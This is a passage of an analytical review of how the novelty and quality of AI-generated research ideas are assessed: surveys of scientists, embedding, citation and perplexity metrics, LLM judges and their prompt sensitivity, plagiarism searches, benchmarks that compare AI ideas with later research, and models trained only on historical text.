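| o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each idea separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, choosing between two ideas | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Best existing reward model tested | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Newly trained model, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Newly trained model, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |

The LLM judge looks worse than guessing in the first row because it often gave both ideas the same score, which could never match the scientist's preference. When it had to choose, its accuracy rose to about 60%, and the biology model's lead over it shrank to between three and eight percentage points. But these choices were unreliable, because the judges' answers changed considerably when the team swapped the order of the ideas or asked which was worse instead of which was better.

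For comparison, Bao and colleagues report that on a different task, two sets of human reviewers at 46 conferences, many of them in computer science, agreed 61% of the time on which of two submissions was better. No second scientist rated the hypotheses in the survey, so nobody knows how often another biologist would have matched the author's choice. The conference figure is also lower than it might be if the same people had reviewed both papers in each pair, so Bao and colleagues call it a minimum that a useful model should exceed.

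The reward model had a further advantage, because its prompt included the author's own hypotheses. Authors tended to rate ideas that resembled those hypotheses as less novel, so the model could have gained some of its accuracy on novelty just by measuring the resemblance. It may still help predict what a particular scientist will think, but its 69% accuracy doesn't show that it recognises novel science better than human reviewers do. Its probability score also predicts an author's opinion rather than the outcome of an experiment.

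### Who answered and what they compared

Only 4.7% of the scientists invited gave usable ratings. Bao and colleagues checked for bias and found that respondents were similar to non-respondents in age, publications, citations and earlier use of AI, and that respondents' papers covered 117 subtopics in nearly the same proportions as the full collection. Giving more weight to the kinds of scientist who seldom responded barely changed the results. None of these checks covered opinions of AI, which could easily affect who spends 15 minutes rating its ideas. Some recipients replied with enthusiasm and others with abuse, but the net effect of these attitudes on the ratings is unknown.

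The models are also old: they include GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and o3, and none is later than 2025. Computer scientists have since rated GPT-5.1's proposals far above GPT-4o's, so the Chicago ratings probably understate the quality of current hypotheses. Newer models may still tend to converge and propose too few null hypotheses if these tendencies come from the published literature and from training on human preferences, but someone would need to repeat the survey to find out.

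Few people know more about a paper's research problem than its authors, who can spot ideas that specialists have already ruled out. But the authors saw their own hypotheses just before the AI's and were told that AI had written the ones they were rating. Some may have given lower ratings to defend their own answer or because the other came from a machine. Others may have given higher ratings because they were impressed that a model came close to a conclusion that took them years.

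Nobody rated the human hypotheses on the same scale, which is the most serious limit on using these ratings to compare AI with human researchers. The AI hypotheses received average scores near the middle, and in a pilot survey of 400 scientists, 241 were at least content with them. Without human scores, we can't tell from these figures whether the AI hypotheses were better or worse than the scientists' own. The comparison between fields has the same problem. Social scientists gave AI hypotheses the lowest scores for novelty, feasibility and probability, and Bao and colleagues suggest that models struggle where experts disagree about basic questions. Social scientists might equally be harsher judges of every hypothesis, including one another's. A blind survey that mixed AI and human hypotheses and sent them to other specialists on the same problem could separate these explanations.

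### A change in the literature since ChatGPT

Bao and colleagues also looked for signs of the same patterns in about 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts with no null claims had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, more sharply in medicine, where AI is more common. The range of topics in medicine widened and then narrowed.

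They attribute these changes to language models, but the timing alone is weak evidence. ChatGPT became available to every field at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare against, and medicine and social science differ in many ways besides their use of AI. The program that identified AI use looked for papers that study AI or use it as a method, so it could not tell which authors had written with a chatbot. A chatbot asked to make an abstract more compelling might cut the sentence about a null finding, which would change the count even though the research was the same.

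An accompanying simulation assumes that AI lets a field run more studies but makes their errors more alike. If the correlation between errors is 0.20, even a million studies of one question provide as much information as five independent ones, by the same formula that applied to the Stanford reviews. The simulation also assumes that AI suppresses null results, so it can illustrate the damage this would do but is not evidence that it is happening.

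## Automated measures of novelty and how far they can be trusted

Expert ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and an AI system can produce ideas much faster than people can read them. Researchers have therefore built programs that score novelty. Most either use a formula to compare a proposal with earlier papers or prompt a language model to rate the proposal's novelty.

### Distance from earlier papers

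The simplest formula uses embeddings. A program computes an embedding for the new idea x and for every earlier paper p in a collection, then takes the distance to the nearest paper:

novelty(x) = the smallest value of 1 − cos(x, p)

An idea scores 0 if it is identical to one in the collection of earlier papers. The score depends on the collection as much as on the idea, because a paper missing from the collection cannot lower the score.

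In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) tested nearest-paper distance and nine other systems without needing anyone to judge which papers were novel. They changed the collection of papers and checked whether the scores moved in the right direction. For example, adding a copy of a paper to the collection should make that paper look less novel. The nearest-paper distance fell for practically every copy and for 99% of paraphrases. But when they reworded a quarter of a paper's claims and added each one to a different earlier paper, the distance fell in only 66% of cases.

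They also gathered 197 cases in which reviewers for ICLR, an AI conference, disputed a paper's novelty and named an earlier paper as the reason. Adding the named paper to the collection lowered the score in only a quarter of these cases. In the rest, the score did not change because another paper was already closer. The named paper was typically about the eighth closest, so an average over the nearest twenty papers would include it more than half the time.

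Changes in a field's language also affect the measure. On average, papers were slightly farther from later work (0.259) than from the most recent earlier work (0.252), though they should be closer to later work because it may have absorbed their contributions. Liu and Zhai suspect that the scores reflect when papers were written more than what they contain.

### Unusual combinations of cited sources

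Brian Uzzi and colleagues published the best-known measure of unusual combinations in 2013. It ignores the text and looks at which journals a paper cites together. For each pair of journals, a program counts how often papers cite both, then shuffles the citations at random many times to find how often this would happen by chance:

z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

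If 40 papers cite a pair of journals together and the shuffled counts average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the pair's z-score is −3, which makes the combination unusually rare. Because a long reference list contains many pairs, Uzzi and colleagues used the lowest tenth of a paper's z-scores to measure its novelty and the median to measure how conventional it was overall. The papers most likely to become highly cited had mostly conventional references and a few unusual pairs.

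Schopf and Färber point out in *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) that such statistics cannot recognise the same idea when it is expressed in different terms. The method also needs a reference list, which a short proposal usually lacks. An AI system trained to get high scores could learn to cite an irrelevant journal.

### How surprising a text is to a language model

Language models assign a probability to every token, so they also provide a measure of surprise. Perplexity averages this over the N tokens of a text:

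perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p(token | all earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 9 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) computed perplexity for the abstracts of more than two million papers. They used only papers that appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. The table gives the averages for one model, Llama 3.

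| Papers | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary research articles | 9.15 |
| Nominated as unsurprising by a panel of scientists | 9.14 |
| Nominated as surprising by the panel | 13.20 |
| *Physics World*'s ten breakthroughs of 2024 | 11.02 |
| Papers cited in *Nature*'s list of ten people who shaped science in 2024 | 12.25 |
| Retracted research articles | 12.09 |

The panel's nominations suggest that perplexity captures something scientists recognise as surprise. But retracted articles scored about as high as the celebrated ones, so perplexity cannot distinguish a breakthrough from a serious mistake. Surprising papers were more common in the most and least prestigious journals. In the arts and humanities, higher perplexity was associated with less prestigious journals and fewer citations.

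Unusual wording raises perplexity too. Zhang and Evans illustrate the measure with an abstract about how liquids turn into glass, in which the model gave the start of the phrase "distortions-sensitive" a probability of about one in 500,000. The analysis may be original, but the phrase is also awkward English. They found that replacing words with synonyms changed an abstract's score by less than half a standard deviation. This suggests that vocabulary has a limited effect on the score, but it doesn't rule out an effect of clumsy grammar.

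Perplexity is a poor way to compare the novelty of AI and human researchers' ideas. A language model mostly picks tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its writing tends to have low perplexity even when the idea is unusual.

### A nonsensical idea and a deep one

Suppose the earlier literature consists of one sentence, "The Sun moves around the Earth." One person then proposes "The Earth moves around the Sun," and another proposes "The Sun dissolves in the grammar of kidneys."

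In this simplified example, each sentence's vector counts its words, except "the", "in" and "of". This leaves four different words in each sentence, so every vector has length 2. The proposal about the Earth has the same four words as the earlier sentence, so the cosine is 4 / (2 × 2) = 1 and the distance is 0. The proposal about kidneys shares only "Sun", so the cosine is 1 / (2 × 2) = 0.25 and the distance is 0.75.

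For the citations, suppose the proposal about the Earth cites two astronomy journals that 900 papers cite together, compared with 500 expected by chance and a standard deviation of 40. The other proposal cites an astronomy journal and a kidney journal that one paper cites together, compared with 10 expected by chance and a standard deviation of 3. For the perplexity, suppose a model gives the four words of the first proposal probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.01, and those of the second 0.1, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.0001.

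| Measure | "The Earth moves around the Sun" | "The Sun dissolves in the grammar of kidneys" |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest paper | 0 | 0.75 |
| z-score of the cited pair (lower is more unusual) | +10 | −3 |
| Perplexity | 10 | 1,000 |

All three measures rate the nonsense as more novel than the proposal that overturned astronomy. Real embeddings partly reflect word order, so the distance for the first proposal would not be exactly zero, but probably small.

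Artiles and colleagues address half of this problem by scoring coherence separately, which should reject the kidney example. A coherence score would not help identify the new theory about the Earth as novel, because a system that describes ideas by their parts would find the same parts in the old theory and the new one.

### Searching for the source of an idea

Experts can also look for the earlier paper themselves. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and told them to presume plagiarism and search for the source. Reviewers in earlier trials had less reason to search because they only rated novelty. Forty of the documents came from the program that Si and colleagues built for the Stanford trial. That program instructs the model not to copy the papers it retrieves.

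Each expert received five proposals and examined the three closest to their expertise, often spending more than an hour on one. They used a rubric to score each proposal's overlap with existing work. The top two scores meant that the method matched existing work point for point or borrowed a significant part of it. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the earlier papers whether they agreed. These researchers confirmed the overlap for 12 of the 50 proposals (24%). Including overlap claims that nobody could verify raises the figure to 36%.

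The 50 included ten sample documents from the Stanford trial and from the AI Scientist, an early research agent. Gupta had examined these ten in exploratory work and given six of them one of the top two scores. If the source authors confirmed all six, the other 40 contained six confirmed cases, a rate of 15%. The rate for typical proposals could therefore be noticeably below 24%. It could also be higher, since an expert can easily miss a source in an hour or two.

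A model that proposes an existing method has not proposed something new to science, but calling this "plagiarism" may suggest more than the evidence supports. The model may be reproducing a paper from its training text, or it may have arrived at the same method from common background knowledge.

The documents had passed the plagiarism checks built into the research agents. To find out why, Gupta and Pruthi had a language model deliberately plagiarise known papers, then tried several detectors on the results. None was adequate, including Turnitin (a commercial plagiarism checker) and language models connected to a literature search. A detector has to find the right earlier paper and then recognise that the two methods are the same, and the main difficulty was finding the paper. When a model describes an old method in new terms, it leaves few matching words for a search to use.

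Liu and Zhai's results fit this explanation. They tested OpenNovelty, a system that uses a language model to check each of a paper's contributions against earlier work. Each test collection held one or two thousand papers on a single subject. OpenNovelty traced every exact copy and at least 96% of paraphrases to the planted source. When a paper's claims were scattered among many others, it still traced 76% to 78% of them, and it wrongly flagged none of the 99 untouched papers. So language models can compare methods quite well once they have the right paper, but the full scientific literature is far larger than these collections.

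### Would human proposals do better?

Gupta and Pruthi's paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. But one reviewer objected that the experts had not searched for the sources of any human-written papers, so nobody could tell whether 24% was unusually high.

In reply, Gupta and Pruthi used Claude to extract complaints of this kind from reviews of 990 papers submitted to four conferences in 2016 and 2017. Reviewers described an overlap serious enough for one of the top two scores in about 3% of the papers overall, with a range of 0.8% to 6.3% by conference.

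This comparison is weak because those reviewers had not been told to presume plagiarism. Gupta and Pruthi changed the instructions because ordinary reviewers had missed the overlaps in the AI documents. If a normal review misses most overlaps in AI proposals, it probably misses many in human papers too.

Human researchers usually know their subfield, and they risk their reputation if a colleague recognises the idea as someone else's. A hostile search for plagiarism should therefore find less in a paper that took a year than in a proposal that a model wrote in minutes. It is less clear that the human proposals from the Stanford trial would do much better than the AI ones, because the writers thought up most of them on the spot. Settling this would require mixing human and AI proposals, hiding who wrote them, and giving experts the same instruction to presume plagiarism.

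### Judges that avoid calling an idea old

Many research agents use an LLM judge to decide whether an idea is novel. Schopf and Färber tested such judges with RINoBench, a collection of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers had to score novelty separately. Schopf and Färber kept only papers on which the reviewers roughly agreed and converted the average novelty score to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). A language model briefly summarized each paper's problem, aim and method. The judges read this summary and the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers, then scored the idea's novelty and explained the score.

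Seven models were tested on 277 of the ideas. The reviewers had rated 15 of these as not novel, and no model identified any of them. Most of the models' scores were 3 or 4. Their explanations were much better than their scores. They usually included the same overlaps with earlier work that the reviewers had mentioned, but rarely concluded that the idea was old.

The main measure of accuracy was the F1 score. For each category it combines precision P, the share of the model's choices of that category that were right, with recall R, the share of the category that the model found:

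F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best result, 17.2, averaged over the five categories and multiplied by 100. Random guessing that used each score as often as the reviewers did would get about 20. GPT-5's scores were off by 0.93 points on average, while giving every idea a 3 would produce an average error of only 0.86.

Some of this failure may be due to the reviewers' scores. Liu and Zhai looked at ICLR papers from the same two years with extremely high or low novelty ratings, and found that the rating matched the decision to accept or reject in at least 93% of cases. One LLM judge reproduced the ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.69 for technical novelty. But the correlation hardly changed when Liu and Zhai replaced the judge's summary of related work with one for a random paper. It disappeared when they looked only at accepted papers, so the judge was apparently recognising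 good papers. A judge that assessed only novelty might do badly on RINoBench, although it should still recognise some of the 15 oldest ideas.

### An attempted repair

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) tested six more models on RINoBench, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and the best average F1 score was 17.1. They suspected that the models form a more accurate judgment while reasoning but then give a safe answer in the middle of the scale.

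Their method tries to read this judgment before the model answers. The model first reasons about the idea using descriptions of the five categories, without numbers. When the model finishes, the program takes its hidden state, the list of internal numbers it would use to predict the next token. A simple statistical classifier, trained on 1,104 ideas with known scores, predicts the category from this hidden state. The program then inserts the predicted category into the model's text, and the model writes an explanation to match it.

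With nine open models, this raised the average F1 score by 22.3% over the best competing method for each model, and let most of them recognise some ideas at the bottom of the scale. That is a relative gain, and the scores were still low. They ranged from 20.0 to 25.2 and averaged about 22, only slightly above random guessing.

Schopf and colleagues found that the classifier usually did best when it used the hidden state from the end of the reasoning. When it used the one from the very start, its average score was about 20, the same as guessing. This supports their claim that the models form a judgment as they reason, but a difference of two points on 277 ideas is small. The method also needs access to a model's hidden states, so outsiders cannot use it on the leading closed models.

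### One sentence in the prompt

RINoBench covers only human ideas, but people mostly use LLM judges on ideas from AI. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues tested judges on both kinds of idea in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026). ICLR no longer collected novelty scores, so they used Claude Opus 4.6 to find passages in its 2026 reviews that praised or disputed a paper's originality. A human annotator agreed with the model on 47 of 50 passages.

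An idea counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the paper was accepted with ratings in the top tenth of its area. The less novel ideas came from rejected papers in the bottom tenth whose originality most reviewers disputed and none praised. This produced 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones. Opus removed experimental results from the abstracts, because a new proposal would not have any.

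Sternlicht and colleagues deliberately used a simple method to generate the AI ideas. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model more than a year old, only the name of a research area and asked for a novel idea. The model had one attempt, with no access to the literature and no feedback. They assumed its ideas would be less novel than highly rated papers unanimously praised for originality.

Six models judged pairs of ideas, choosing the more novel one in each. Because the order of the ideas can affect the choice, the researchers asked three times in each order and took the majority verdict. In one version of the prompt, they told the judge that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one. In another, they left out the reviewers and just asked which idea was novel. The table shows how often each judge was right, with a tie counted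 as half.

| Judge | Two human ideas, reviewers mentioned | Two human ideas, not mentioned | Human and AI idea, reviewers mentioned | Human and AI idea, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.8% | 75.6% | 66.2% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.2% | 79.9% | 95.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 75.6% | 100.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.3% | 76.0% | 82.5% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.0% | 82.1% | 84.4% | 78.2% |
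| GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 78.2% | 94.8% | 45.8% |

GPT-5.4 changed the most. When the prompt did not mention the reviewers, its accuracy on the mixed pairs fell by 52.6 points in the stricter count that Sternlicht and colleagues emphasise, which treats a tie as a failure, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. At least one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong, so the judge is unstable even if some labels are mistaken. It had seemed fairly steady on pairs of human ideas, so a check on human papers alone would have missed the problem.

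When the researchers rewrote all the ideas as short plans in one format, the effects kept their direction and some became larger, so differences in writing style are not the main explanation. Mentioning reviewers may instead lead a judge to assess whether conference reviewers would like an idea rather than whether it is novel. A judge could do well that way because the novel ideas all came from highly rated papers. Opus 4.6's perfect score is therefore weaker evidence that it can assess novelty than it appears.

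To check the assumption about the AI ideas, a computer science professor spent about five hours judging 30 pairs of one human and one AI idea, without knowing which was which. In 25 of the pairs, the strongest judge, Opus 4.6, had failed to pick the human idea. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30 and considered none of the AI ideas novel. For example, the professor dismissed one AI idea, a model that tracks how events in sound influence events in video, as a shallow combination of old techniques.

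This result shows that the judge can be wrong where an expert is confident. It is much weaker evidence about how AI compares with human researchers in general, because it compares one quick attempt by an older model with some of the best-received papers at a major conference and relies on one expert.

Extra resources seldom made the judges reliable. Lowering reasoning effort reduced scores by at most seven points and sometimes raised them. Showing a judge five related abstracts helped some models but also caused new mistakes. When the abstracts described the parts of an idea separately, a judge dismissed a combination that reviewers had praised as original. When none of the abstracts fully covered an AI idea, a judge called the idea novel, although it had correctly rejected it without the abstracts. A judge built on the newer GPT-5.6, with unlimited literature searches, did worse than Opus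 4.6 with the five abstracts and cost about ten times as much.

Sternlicht and colleagues also used the judges to compare the ideas of two AI models. Changing the prompt altered between 13% and 56.5% of a judge's verdicts. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the stronger Claude model's idea in 38.3% of pairs with one prompt and 66.9% with another. Depending on one sentence in the prompt, a developer could therefore report that a new system is clearly more original or that it isn't.

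### What each measure is fit for

Text distance is suited to finding copies and close paraphrases and to removing duplicates from a large batch of ideas. It is risky for comparing AI's ideas with people's because the texts also differ in other ways. Gupta and Pruthi could tell Claude's titles and abstracts from human ones with 98.6% accuracy, so a difference in average distance might reflect only how Claude writes.

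Citation combinations are more useful for studying large numbers of finished papers, where odd references in a few of them matter little. Perplexity can help an editor or funder find unusual human-written papers, as long as someone then judges whether they are brilliant or wrong.

A search for prior work gives the most definite answer when it succeeds, because one confirmed source is enough to show that an idea is old. A failed search may only mean that the source was hard to find. Language models can help by suggesting possible sources and comparing them with the idea claim by claim, with an expert making the final decision.

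LLM judges can do a rough first sort when mistakes do little harm, but even then they may not recognise duplicates. Liu and Zhai tested the kind of tournament that ranked the Stanford proposals and found that adding a paraphrase of a paper lowered its rank about as much as adding an unrelated paper. LLM judges also agreed only weakly with the 6,749 scientists in the Chicago survey. Anyone who relies on LLM judges for a claim about novelty, including researchers who use Gemini models to judge papers written by AI agents, should show that the result holds under several reasonable prompts and on the kind of text being judged.

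## Tests that compare AI ideas with later research

Another way to judge an idea is to see whether scientists later pursue it. Evaluators can avoid waiting years by choosing a cutoff date in the past. They give a model only the literature from before that date, ask it for ideas, and use a program to compare those ideas with what scientists published afterwards. An idea could count as a success if someone published something similar, an experiment confirmed it, or the matching papers attracted citations. Confirmation would be the best evidence, but most of these tests use publication and citations because a program can count them.

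### Matching ideas to later papers

In *HindSight*, Bo Jiang (2026) set the cutoff date at June 2023 and collected 27,589 papers on ten AI topics from the following 30 months. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, wrote 200 ideas. For half, it started from an existing paper and searched the earlier literature, while for the rest it had only the name of a topic.

The program used embeddings to find up to 20 later papers with a similarity of at least 0.96 to each idea. Each matching paper received an impact score

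h = 0.6·c + 0.4·v

where c is the paper's citation count, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the collection, and v is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 if it did not. The idea's score is the highest h among its matches, or zero if it has none.

One idea, for an add-on that gives users more control over an image generator, had a similarity of 0.977 to a paper called IP-Adapter, which had 1,397 citations. If citation counts in the collection ran from 0 to 10,000, c is about 0.14 and the citations add 0.6 × 0.14 = 0.084 to the score. The match then scores 0.484 if the paper appeared at a leading conference and 0.084 if it did not. Another idea matched a paper with 53 citations, which would add only 0.003 on the same assumption, but a leading conference would raise the score to 0.403. A little-cited conference paper can therefore score almost five times as high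 as a widely cited paper published elsewhere.

The ideas written with a literature search scored 0.297 on average, compared with 0.119 for the others. At least one later paper was a match for 81% of the ideas in the first group and 42% in the second. An LLM judge gave the two groups nearly the same overall rating. Reading the literature helped this model anticipate research, but Jiang included no ideas from people, so the result doesn't show whether scientists would have done better.

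Among the ideas written with a search, the ones the LLM judge rated as more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that sound original. Some of the ideas were vague. One, a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI agents, got 8 out of 10 from the judge but matched no later paper. But a perfect judge of novelty might produce the same correlation. Most papers extend recent work, so an idea that is far from the earlier literature will usually be far from papers from the next 30 months too. The score also doesn't account for whether an idea was already old in June 2023.

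A more basic problem is leakage, which occurs when a model's training data already covers the later work it is supposed to anticipate. Leakage was possible here because Llama's training data ran to December 2023 and could have included target papers from the six months after the cut-off, such as IP-Adapter, which came out in August 2023. Jiang nevertheless describes those six months as a safety margin. Leakage may have raised the scores of both groups of ideas, but it doesn't easily explain the gap between them, since the same model generated both.

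### Predicting which papers people will cite

Researchers can also use later citations to test whether a model recognises promising work by other people. In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) trained a small network to predict a paper's citations from its title, abstract and date, using nearly three million papers. For papers from early 2021, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the citations those papers received over five years. The correlation was 0.47 for PageRank, a measure that gives more weight to citations from influential papers.

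Li and Jacobson also compared MIRAI with two chatbots on 62,555 papers from early 2024, using training data from before that year. The correlation with two-year citations was 0.58 for MIRAI, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.31 for Hermes 3, a version of Llama. The chatbots had no special training for the task, and no scientists attempted it. Part of MIRAI's success may also come from recognising fields in which papers attract many citations, because the study did not adjust citation counts for field.

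*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced that advantage by pairing papers from the same field and period. The study took 720,341 pairs in which one paper had clearly more citations, and trained models by reinforcement learning to pick that paper. The best model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen, was right on 83.1% of pairs from 2025, after the period covered by its training pairs. It scored 71.7% before this training. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the more-cited paper whichever was listed first, so random guessing would score 25%. On the main test, the trained model scored 82.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training, so the training mostly brought a small model up to the level of a much more powerful one.

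Tong and colleagues call this ability scientific taste, but citations partly reflect fashion. A modest improvement to a popular method can collect more citations in a year than a deep result in a neglected field. The trained model also did well at predicting which papers would get more attention online (86.3%) and higher scores from conference reviewers (88.5%), so it has clearly learned to predict what researchers notice. But short-term attention can be a poor guide to what matters. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866 and biologists largely ignored them until 1900, so they would have failed a test that ended after 30 months, or even 30 years.

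### Recognising an idea and having one

A judge chooses among ideas that someone has already produced. A chemist who would never have thought of a ring of carbon atoms might still have seen its appeal when Kekulé proposed it. Researchers also sometimes have good ideas and discard them.

An AI system needs to both write excellent ideas and recognize them. Even a perfect judge can't find an excellent idea if the model never writes one, and an imperfect judge can miss one that the model does write. Suppose a model writes 32 ideas, one of them excellent, and a judge that picks the better of two ideas 83% of the time runs a knockout tournament. The excellent idea has to win five rounds, so its probability of winning the tournament is 0.83⁵, or about 39%.

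Tong and colleagues also used a smaller version of their judge to train a second model to write research ideas. The second model wrote several follow-up ideas to a paper, the judge compared every pair, and training reinforced the ideas that won most often. A panel of three language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. The trained model also won 54.2% of comparisons with GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the same three models made up the panel. Nobody carried out the ideas, and the Stanford trials showed that scores can fall substantially when people do.

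Li and Jacobson used their citation predictor, MIRAI, to choose among ideas that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written by combining an influential older paper with a recent one. GPT-5.4 then compared these choices with ideas that Claude itself had selected. It judged Claude's selection better in 62% of trials and MIRAI's better in 22%, with the rest tied. MIRAI may still have chosen the ideas that would attract more citations, but the recent papers dated from 2026, so there was no later research to test this against.

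### Comparing AI proposals with a year of research

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models propose what researchers go on to do. Agents built on six models searched the literature available at the end of 2025 in four areas of AI and computing, then wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The study compared these with papers published from January to August 2026. One language model summarised each proposal and paper by its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another judged which of these parts matched, and rarer kinds of match counted for more.

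The baseline was how well the 2026 papers matched one another. On average, the AI proposals reached 18% of this baseline for ideas and 26% for the sources they cited. Making the groups of proposals up to 17 times larger raised the scores only slightly.

The AI proposals matched the papers' problems more often than their solutions. For example, some language models consist of many specialised parts called experts, and fetching these from slow memory takes time. One 2026 paper describes retraining the component that chooses the experts so that it reuses recent ones. An AI proposal for the same problem was to leave the model unchanged and predict which experts it would need next. Another proposal did include the retraining, but such matches were rare.

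The baseline favours people, because someone writing in August 2026 could read papers from that January, while the agents had access to nothing from after 2025. Some of the gap therefore reflects missing information. The six models were also mostly small or mid-sized, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the strongest models might do better.

Leakage seems not to have helped the models much in this test. Two of them were released in 2025 and cannot have been trained on the 2026 papers, yet they reached about 26% of the human level for ideas, compared with 14% for the four newer models. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings from expert reviewers, so an idea that matches later research is evidently not always a good one.

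The reviewers also helped with the problem of good ideas that nobody has pursued yet. Zhong and colleagues had eleven of the reviewers rate 96 AI proposals and 96 of the papers. Half of the proposals matched a paper, and half of the papers matched a proposal. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| | Overall | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers | 49.5 | 70.7 |
| AI proposals that matched a paper | 39.2 | 54.2 |
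| AI proposals that matched no paper | 37.9 | 46.6 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. That is reasonable for the average proposal, although the overall scores of the two AI groups hardly differ, but there is little evidence that it holds for the best one. The review was also only partly blind in practice, since reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers. IdeaTaste will continue as a public leaderboard that compares new proposals with papers not yet written. This rules out leakage, but it again means waiting for later papers to appear.

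### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the strictest version of this design at a summit in New Delhi in 2026. He suggested training an AI system on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) quotes him as saying that a system would count as artificial general intelligence if it passed, which he defines as having all human cognitive abilities. He said current tools do not produce hypotheses of this calibre, according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026).

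General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that a language model could plausibly derive the theory's consequences from Einstein's starting assumptions, but could not arrive at the assumptions themselves. There were too few observations to infer them from data, and they could not be deduced because deduction starts from them. Einstein had to make what he called a jump. Zahavy thinks AI would need something like a simulation of the physical world to do the same.

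A 1911 cut-off would be an imperfect test of whether a model could develop general relativity on its own. Einstein had already published one of the theory's foundations in 1907, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, so a model that passed might have relied partly on his work. An earlier cut-off would remove this help but make the test even harder.

A pass would be strong evidence that AI can form a concept of the highest importance. A failure would be much less informative, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed. Testing AI on many past discoveries of varying difficulty would give a success rate instead of a single pass or fail.

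A cheaper approach, used in *AInstein* by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, is to restate known discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms and ask ordinary models to solve them. This makes memorised answers harder to retrieve, but a model may still recognise the puzzle. People also supply the question, as in the Chicago survey.

### Models trained only on old text

Several teams have trained models on historical text alone. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) trained TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913 and compared it with other models on an easy set of school science questions. Most have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right.

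| Model | Latest training text | Weights | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

*Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. On its historical knowledge questions, the chat version of talkie scored 22.6, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some questions are unfair to the older models because they concern later knowledge, but a model that gets fewer than half of all the questions right isn't a serious candidate for discovering general relativity.

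Talkie can write a little computer code, although its training text predates digital computers. Levine and colleagues showed it examples of Python programs and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. Its correct answers were all single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward, and it changed a plus sign to a minus to write the decoder, which was new to the model but already known to people.

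Training a model on old text does not fully prevent leakage either. Talkie has information about the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, probably because some of its training documents had the wrong date or a modern introduction. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from their collection, but admit that they cannot eliminate leakage. Training a model to hold a conversation creates a further risk, because developers normally use examples or ratings from modern models. Levine and colleagues, for example, used Claude as a judge, whereas Luo and colleagues allowed only answers built from the words of historical documents.

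The shortage of good text is harder to solve. Scientific papers make up 0.13% of the 54 billion tokens in TypewriterLM's collection, although its books also cover science. Scanning errors also make old text less useful. In one experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human ones, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But both collections are mainly in English, while Einstein and many of the physicists he read wrote in German.

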